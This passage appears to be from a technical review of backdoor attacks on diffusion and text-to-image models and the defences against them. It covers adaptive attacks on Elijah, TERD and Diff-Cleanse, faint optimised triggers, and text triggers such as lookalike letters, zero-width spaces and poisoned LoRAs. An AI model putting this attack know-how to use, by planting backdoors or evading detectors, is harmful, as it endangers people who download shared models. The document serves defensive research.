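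The times don't allow a fair comparison between TERD and Diff-Cleanse. Training a TrojDiff model took more than twice as long on the faster card, so the two groups must have trained for different lengths or with different settings. Diff-Cleanse's search also stops early when it finds a backdoor, so it could take longer on a clean model than the time in the table.

The table also leaves out the time needed to generate images for fine-tuning and for measuring FID. This time is short with a fast sampler, but at the speed An and colleagues report for NCSN, the 6,000 fine-tuning images would take about six hours and the 10,000 images for one FID measurement about ten. Generating these images would take far longer than the repair itself.

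## Can an attacker who knows the defence get around it?

Most of the results so far come from attacks designed before these defences existed. The defences are now public, and the attacker trains the model, so an attacker can try to train a backdoor that avoids one of them. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. The Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse papers each include at least one.

### Attacks that the defenders designed

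An and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on Elijah. In the first, the attacker adds Elijah's own repair loss to the attack's training loss, aiming for a backdoor that the repair can't remove. In the second, the attacker trains the first denoising step, T, on the clean loss alone, because Elijah's search uses only that step. Neither attempt produced a working backdoor. They describe both results only in words, without success rates, and don't name the attack they modified.

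The first failure is consistent with the repair's success. The repair requires the effect of its loss to carry over from step T to later steps. If it does, it should also carry over when an attacker uses that loss during training. An and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a contradiction between the attack's loss and the repair loss. This is true of BadDiffusion, but much less so of TrojDiff, whose network already leaves the trigger out of its predictions.

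The second failure is harder to explain. An and colleagues argue that the shift learned from step T−1 onwards can't work unless step T supplies it. But on the standard schedule, a clean first step leaves the trigger at 99 percent of its strength, so the next step would receive almost exactly the input it was trained on. Some detail of the training may have caused the failure instead.

Mo and colleagues tested TERD against weaker triggers in all three attacks, multiplying the trigger by a factor η between 0 and 1 to make triggered noise harder to tell from clean noise. Detection got worse only when η was extremely low, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff. At those settings the attack also badly damaged normal images, so a user would notice the problem even without TERD.

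This trade-off arises because a backdoored network, like TERD's filter, has to distinguish triggered noise from clean noise, and neither can do so reliably when the two overlap. At a tenth of its strength, the 14×14 white patch from the earlier examples has a length of 2.4. By the filter's error formula, even a defender with an exact copy of that trigger would misclassify 11 percent of inputs. With the same overlap, a network must either respond to some clean noise or ignore some triggered noise. At 29 percent of its strength, the patch is as long as a full-strength 4×4 patch. TERD detected patches of that size every time, so it makes sense that detection held up until η was very low.

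Overlap doesn't fully explain the TrojDiff result, though. TrojDiff also shrinks the noise by the blending factor γ, and at the 0.6 that Mo and colleagues used, the weaker noise alone separates triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. They would overlap only if γ also moved close to 1, and Mo and colleagues don't mention changing it.

For Diff-Cleanse, Jiang and colleagues added a penalty to the attack's loss for any difference between the network's responses to clean and triggered noise at the same step. They expected this to hide the channels that carry the backdoor. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, using four weights for the penalty:

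| Weight of the penalty | Detected | Change in FID after repair | Change in ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.24 | −1.00 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 3.78 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 2.95 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | Training failed | – | – |

At the largest weight, normal images got steadily worse during training. Diff-Cleanse detected and removed the backdoor in every other case. Repair cost slightly more image quality with the penalty than without it, but the difference is about as large as the variation between groups of models in their other experiments. (Jiang and colleagues name VillanDiffusion as the modified attack in their text and BadDiffusion in the caption of their results.)

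The penalty doesn't directly target either stage of Diff-Cleanse. Detection depends on whether the triggered images look alike, so a model that still turns triggered noise into the same hat will be flagged whatever happens inside the network. Repair ranks channels by their weights and gradients. Jiang and colleagues define the penalty to compare only the network's outputs, and two inputs can produce similar outputs while using different channels.

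### How much a defender's own test can prove

Both adaptive attacks tested against Elijah failed to produce a backdoor, so Elijah had nothing to detect or repair. The results apply only to those two training recipes and do not show how Elijah would handle an adaptive backdoor that works. The TERD and Diff-Cleanse tests are more informative because some of the modified backdoors worked. However, Diff-Cleanse was tested on only two penalised models, both with the same trigger and target.

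More fundamentally, an attacker needs only one method that works, while each group of defenders tried one or two. People who have built a defence also have little reason to improve an attack on it after the first version fails. Researchers who publish attacks have the opposite incentive and may give up early on making the defence work. A group with no stake in either could run a more convincing test by first confirming that the backdoor works and normal images are intact, then reporting detection and repair results for those same models.

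### Triggers too faint to see

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) optimise the trigger instead of drawing it by hand. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the trigger, with a cap on how much the trigger can change any pixel value. At a cap of 0.2, a person can hardly see the trigger in noise with a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 5 percent was enough for the attack to work. The average MSE between triggered images and the target was 0.003, roughly what one would expect if 1 percent of the images missed the target. The backdoored model's FID was 11.76, slightly better than the clean model's 12.80.

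People can't see such a trigger, but a filter with an exact copy of it can detect it statistically, so the defender's main difficulty is finding the trigger. The trigger can cover all 3,072 pixel values, and many small changes add up. If it uses the full cap of 0.2 everywhere, its length is 11.1, and the filter would misjudge fewer than 2 inputs in 100 million. With a cap of 0.1, which also gave a working backdoor, the length can reach 5.5 and the error rate can be as low as 0.3 percent. At that length, the trigger is still more than twice as long as the white patch at a tenth of its strength, which helps explain why these backdoors left normal images intact.

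Li and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 model with a cap of 0.2, Elijah returned a noisy, incorrect trigger. Adding that trigger to the input produced only black images instead of the target image of a hat. They conclude that Elijah is entirely ineffective against their attack.

The trigger's invisibility may not be why Elijah failed. Li and colleagues trained the backdoor for deterministic DDIM sampling. Under their formula, the first noise prediction contains the trigger multiplied by a number close to 1, which leaves almost no trace of the trigger at the first step. VillanDiffusion has the same effect on deterministic samplers, and Elijah did badly in that setting in Jiang and colleagues' tests, even with visible triggers. Running Elijah on a visible trigger trained with Li and colleagues' loss would show how much invisibility matters.

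Elijah might still have flagged this model because of the black images. Its detector flags a model whose triggered images are smooth and alike, as black images are. Li and colleagues don't report running the detector, and judged Elijah by whether it recovered the trigger and the target. Flagging the model for its black images would have been right for the wrong reason, and the detector could equally flag a clean model that collapsed in the same way.

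Simpler defences also failed in Li and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning the model for five passes over the full clean training set did not remove the backdoor. Clipping the image at each denoising step had almost no effect on it, and neuron pruning designed for classifiers made the model collapse without revealing the target.

Of the four trigger-inversion defences, Li and colleagues tested only Elijah. In principle, Diff-Cleanse should work better against this backdoor, because it doesn't use the shift scale and the target is still one recognisable picture. TERD compares two noise samples, which cancels the scale, but its first stage operates near step T, where this backdoor leaves little to detect.

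Li and colleagues also describe a version that draws a different trigger for each input from a normal distribution centred on a learned pattern. They expect this to defeat defences that look for one universal trigger, but the average trigger is still a fixed pattern, so the mean of the noise still shifts. As printed, the method also adds a second full-strength noise sample to the first, which doubles the variance of every pixel value. A histogram check like DisDet's should easily catch the increased variance. TERD could also represent such an input, since it already estimates the noise scale for TrojDiff, but Mo and colleagues fix that scale at 1 for the other attacks.

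### Triggers outside the starting noise

All four defences look for a pattern in the noise from which generation starts, but Li and colleagues' second attack does not change that noise. It targets models for text-guided image editing, which fill in a masked part of a user's photograph. A small network generates a different faint trigger for each photograph and adds it to the visible part. The model then generates the hat regardless of the text instruction. In tests without the trigger, the backdoored model edited images almost as well as the clean model, with an FID of 1.01 compared with 1.00.

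Li and colleagues' attack breaks two assumptions, because it has no fixed trigger and doesn't shift the noise. They point out that Elijah doesn't apply to it, since Elijah's loss would be zero from the start. Elijah did repair a BadDiffusion model for filling in photographs, but that model had no separate input for the photograph, so its backdoor was the usual one. The new attack is also more practical than most earlier ones, because the attacker only has to upload a photograph.

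The outputs are still alike, so Diff-Cleanse's basic idea could in principle extend to patterns added to photographs. The defence would search for an input pattern that makes finished images resemble one another, though the search might fail if no single pattern works on every photograph.

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model that both generates images and learns compact descriptions of them. The model cuts an image into patches and compresses each one with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the patches vary most. It then adds noise to the compressed version and learns to reconstruct the image. The trigger is a small block of random noise in the corner of the input image, and the attacker trains the model to treat any image containing that block as the target image.

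Wang and colleagues report that their backdoor resists state-of-the-art defences. Trigger inversion defences, however, were mostly not designed for this kind of attack. The trigger is in an image rather than the starting noise, and the network predicts a compressed clean image rather than noise, so Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion would all need new loss functions before they could be tested fairly. In the printed formulas, the attacker also replaces the compressed version of a triggered image with that of the target, which would mean the network never sees the trigger during training. The code presumably works differently.

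### How defenders have replied

Truong and Le, citing Li and colleagues, warn that an attacker could bypass TERD's model detection by making the trigger resemble ordinary noise. To counter this, PureDiffusion tests both the inverted trigger and the images it produces. With triggers small enough to resemble Gaussian noise, the trigger test caught only 24 percent of backdoored models, but the image test made up for the misses. The image test can succeed only if the inverted trigger changes what the model generates, so PureDiffusion evidently found working triggers even when they were faint.

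Backdoors with three target images violate the image test's assumption that triggered images are alike, and in that experiment the trigger test compensated for the image test. But Truong and Le ran these two experiments separately, and each challenged only one of the tests. They also designed both attacks themselves and report no attack on the search for the trigger, on which both tests depend.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes a new defence that detects and removes backdoors based on how consistent the noise is over time.

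## Do these methods carry over to text-to-image models?

Almost all the published results for Elijah, Diff-Cleanse, TERD and PureDiffusion come from unconditional models, which take no text prompt, and from images of at most 256×256 pixels. Some of the models are latent diffusion models, like Stable Diffusion, but they generate faces without a prompt. Mo and colleagues also tested TERD on score-based models and on consistency models, which turn noise into an image in one or a few steps. TERD classified every model and input correctly with VillanDiffusion backdoors in six configurations. An and colleagues report that a repaired model for filling in damaged photographs kept almost all of its ability, but give no figures. Truong and Le explicitly exclude attacks on the text encoder, the part of a text-to-image model that processes the prompt.

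### Where a text backdoor sits

The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a vector called an embedding. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network use these embeddings to determine what appears in the image and where. An attacker can change the encoder, the denoising network or both. The changes can also come in a LoRA, a small file of weight updates that users download to add a style or a character to a base model.

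| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example of a trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | A lookalike letter "o" | The model follows a different prompt |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | "beautiful dog" | A zebra replaces the dog |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | An invisible space, or "I like this photo." | Usually a change to part of the image |
| VillanDiffusion, text version | LoRA on the denoising network | "latte" | One fixed image |
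| MasqLoRA | LoRA on both parts | "cool car" | An object or style the attacker chose |

Rickrolling shows how little these attacks share with BadDiffusion. In an example from *BlackMirror* (2026), the prompt is "a phôto of a dog", with a circumflex on the first "o". A clean model draws a dog and the backdoored model draws a cat. The attacker retrains only the encoder, so that prompts containing that letter get nearly the same embeddings as a prompt the attacker chose. The denoising network keeps its original weights and starts from ordinary noise, but it draws a cat because the embeddings it receives are nearly the same as those for a cat prompt.

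### What is left of trigger inversion

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion look for traces of a trigger in the starting noise, but a text trigger adds nothing to that noise. The Rickrolling attack leaves the denoising network unchanged, so all three methods would give the same results as on a clean model. TERD's input filter would accept every triggered request because the noise it checks is clean.

Diff-Cleanse's basic idea is more likely to carry over. A defender could search for a prompt, instead of a noise pattern, that makes the generated images resemble one another. However, this search is much harder. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, points out that text is discrete, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps, and that an attacker can append, prepend or replace words. Stable Diffusion 1.5's tokenizer has about 49,000 tokens. Generating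 16 images for each token, at one image per second, would take about nine days, and there are 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers. A defender could search the continuous space of embeddings instead, but the result might not correspond to anything a user can type.

Text-to-image models also have far more natural triggers, because prompts are meant to make images alike. A request for the Mona Lisa, for example, should give much the same picture from any noise. Diff-Cleanse's entropy loss rejects blank images and noise, but not a recognisable picture that a user might legitimately want. A better test would add the same word to many unrelated prompts and check whether the images converge. That should expose a word that always produces one fixed image, but not EvilEdit, which only replaces dogs with zebras, and the zebras can still differ from image to image.

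Results for UFID, a detector that relies on the similarity of outputs, fit this expectation. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s experiments, UFID classified 92 percent of prompts correctly for VillanDiffusion but only 51 to 67 percent for the other attacks, where guessing would give 50 percent.

### Defences that inspect a prompt

T2IShield (Wang, Zhang, Shan and Chen, 2024) was an early defence for text-to-image models. Lin and colleagues describe it as detecting a triggered prompt, locating the trigger, and then mitigating the backdoor. Detection relies on cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token influences each part of the image. A trigger tends to take over the maps of the other tokens. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew et al. (2024) found that this doesn't happen with backdoors planted by textual inversion, which teaches a model a new word from a few pictures.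 T2IShield is therefore unlikely to catch those backdoors.

TNC-Detect, the detection half of *Backdoor Sentinel*, is one of two newer detectors that track the denoising process over time. It measures how much the noise prediction changes from one step to the next. It estimates the normal range for each step from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt that falls outside that range at any monitored step. Its average accuracy over five attacks was 86 percent. The best earlier method, NaviT2I, which masks tokens and measures how the network's neurons respond at the first step, reached 75 percent.

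*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NDDL, which trains a small network on benign prompts to predict how the attention maps, the partly denoised image and the noise predictions will change at the next step. NDDL flags a prompt when the prediction errors over a short run of steps are unusually large. Its accuracy was 97 to 99 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On BadT2I, accuracy was 99 percent with all three signals but 59 to 64 percent with only one.

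NDDL then looks for the trigger by replacing each word with filler such as "the" or "of" and checking whether the prompt still looks abnormal. It found every trigger token in 96 to 99 percent of prompts with short triggers, and in 89 percent when the trigger was a whole sentence. This is localisation rather than inversion, because it works only after somebody has submitted a prompt containing the trigger.

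The two papers tested some of the same detectors on the same attacks and got very different accuracies:

| Detector | BadT2I, *Backdoor Sentinel* | BadT2I, Li and colleagues | EvilEdit, *Backdoor Sentinel* | EvilEdit, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50–52% | 85% | 49–51% | 85% |
| UFID | 51–59% | 72% | 54% | 63% |
| NaviT2I | 75–91% | 96% | 63% | 95% |
| The paper's own method | 91–94% | 99% | 74% | 99% |

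Part of the gap on EvilEdit may come from a weak attack. The EvilEdit model in *Backdoor Sentinel* had an ASR of 47 percent, so more than half of the triggered prompts produced normal images. A detector that flagged every successful activation and nothing else would score about 73 percent, almost exactly what TNC-Detect achieved.

The papers used different prompts, image captions in one and prompts from real users in the other, which may matter for a method based on attention maps. Neither a weak attack nor badly chosen thresholds can explain the BadT2I results, because ASR was 100 percent and T2IShield also did poorly on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Until someone runs the detectors on shared models and prompts, T2IShield's accuracy on BadT2I could be anywhere between chance and 85 percent.

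NDDL's 98 percent on Rickrolling is also surprising. If the altered encoder imitated the attacker's prompt perfectly, the denoising process would look the same as it does for an ordinary request for the same picture. The imitation must therefore have flaws that NDDL detects, and a more careful attacker might reduce them.

### Finding the trigger without seeing it

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to trigger inversion for text. It examines a suspect LoRA without any triggered prompts or generated images. The defender needs the base model and some benign LoRAs for comparison.

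Their method uses a trace that training leaves in the weights. Suppose a LoRA changes a cross-attention matrix by ΔW. Each training example contributes an error signal δ_i multiplied by the embedding of the token it contains. The trigger appears in many examples, so its contributions add up to roughly

ΔW ≈ −η (Σ δ_i) h̄ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and h̄ is the trigger's average embedding. The LoRA's response to any token w, with embedding h(w), is then

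ΔW h(w) ≈ −η (Σ δ_i) (h̄ · h(w)).

The response is large when the token's embedding points in the same direction as the trigger's. Like the shift in BadDiffusion's noise predictions, this response lets a defender measure something that depends on the unknown trigger. Because the vocabulary is finite, Liu and Zhang can try every token instead of optimising.

To score a whole LoRA that modifies the denoising network, they divide the sum of its five highest token scores by the sum of its twenty highest. The ratio is 0.25 if all twenty are equal and approaches 1 if a few tokens dominate. For LoRAs that modify the text encoder, they look for the token whose embedding has moved furthest. They flag a LoRA if its score reaches the 90th percentile of scores for benign LoRAs.

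On 840 backdoored and 840 benign LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, this scan detected 96.6 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the benign files. The highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 89 percent of cases, and at least one of the top five did in 99 percent. A scan takes 0.4 seconds, or 3.4 seconds with the text encoder included, not counting loading time. False alarms limit its use as an automatic filter. If one LoRA in a hundred had a backdoor, there would be about eleven false alarms for each real detection. But the scan also produces a list of candidate triggers, so a user can generate images with the top five and inspect them.

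Liu and Zhang found that most neighbours of the trigger in embedding space also activate the backdoor, so text backdoors respond to a range of similar triggers, much as noise backdoors do. When a trigger has several tokens, Liu and Zhang count the scan as successful if it finds any one of them, so it may not return the whole phrase.

### Removing a text backdoor

Elijah's repair has a close counterpart for text-to-image models in *Sealing The Backdoor*. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, this method trains the model to respond to a prompt with the trigger as the backdoored model responds to the same prompt without it. Elijah uses its frozen copy as a reference in the same way, but its trigger is a noise pattern instead of a phrase. *Sealing The Backdoor* assumes that the defender knows the trigger phrase, though it remains quite effective with only part of it.

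*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* also starts from a known trigger. It reports removing 100 percent of backdoors that alter pixels in the image, with a score of 0.70 on CLIP-IQA, an automatic rating of image quality that isn't comparable with FID. TokenScanner could find the trigger for either method, which would then remove the backdoor, much as Elijah does, but Liu and Zhang did not test a repair.

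TNC-Detox, the repair half of *Backdoor Sentinel*, doesn't reconstruct the trigger at all. It starts from one flagged prompt:

1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, adding scenery or style while keeping the original description, so the unknown trigger stays in.
2. A second image model, which must behave normally on this prompt, draws the reference pictures.
3. The suspect model trains on noisy copies of those pictures, paired with the triggered prompts, and learns to predict their noise correctly. Another loss term pushes its predictions for these pictures away from its predictions for the backdoored ones.

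Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found anomalies. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an NVIDIA A100. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows, with FID measured on prompts without the trigger:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
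| EvilEdit | 47% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 93% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

Average FID fell slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because of the model in the last row. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a particular subject from a few pictures, had apparently degraded that model. FID rose by an average of 15 percent for the other three. These figures may also make the repair look better than it is, because they compare each model's images with those of a clean reference model instead of real photographs, and the repair trains on a reference model's pictures.

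TNC-Detox needs a triggered prompt, so it can't clean a downloaded model until someone has used the backdoor. It also needs a second model that handles the prompt normally. In these experiments, that was the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clean version of the model being repaired. A defender who has the clean version can use it instead, so the repair is only useful if the suspect model has learned something worth keeping.

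### Are text backdoors easy to handle?

Mo and colleagues left text triggers out of TERD partly because they considered such triggers easy to defend against, by purifying the text encoder or by additional human inspection. Purifying the encoder is a good defense against Rickrolling, since a defender can replace a suspect encoder with a trusted copy. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support. It breaks up the trigger by rewriting each prompt into one with a different meaning but a similar picture, and reports that this is particularly effective against attacks on the encoder. But a clean encoder does not stop EvilEdit, which changes the cross-attention weights. Three of the seven attack settings in Liu and Zhang's tests also leave the encoder unchanged.

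A person reading the prompt can spot clumsy triggers such as "mignneko", but not BadT2I's zero-width space, which is invisible, or a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter. A simple program could catch both of these by checking character codes. Neither a person nor such a program would flag "coffee" or "beautiful cat", and some of the triggers in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) are grammatical patterns with no fixed words.

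Text triggers are also easier to deliver than noise triggers, because every text-to-image service accepts prompts and a user can unknowingly set off a backdoor by typing an ordinary phrase. The later evidence therefore supports Mo and colleagues only for backdoors confined to the encoder and for triggers that a person or a program could flag as odd.

### Newer architectures and video

Most of these experiments use older versions of Stable Diffusion, whose denoising network is a U-Net. Many newer models use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Stable Diffusion 3 also predicts a velocity, the direction in which the image should move, instead of the noise. *Backdoor Sentinel* therefore had to replace its noise statistic with the change in the image between steps. It then detected BadT2I with 77 percent accuracy for the one-token trigger and 85 percent for the sentence, while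 NaviT2I did no better than guessing. NDDL reached 91 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the attack was Rickrolling, and 92 percent on PixArt-α, another transformer. Elijah's loss is also written for noise predictions, so it would need to be adapted for models that predict velocity.

Video models give an attacker more ways to hide a backdoor. In *BadVideo* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues planted text-triggered backdoors in two video generators, LaVie and the transformer-based Open-Sora. One version splits an offensive word between frames, so no single frame contains it. Human viewers found the attacker's content in 80 to 94 percent of the triggered videos. The rest of each video still follows the user's prompt, so a test for near-identical outputs would probably miss the backdoor. In *BadAction* (2026), the trigger is a user's control signal in an interactive video model, an input that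 defences such as T2IShield and UFID don't examine.
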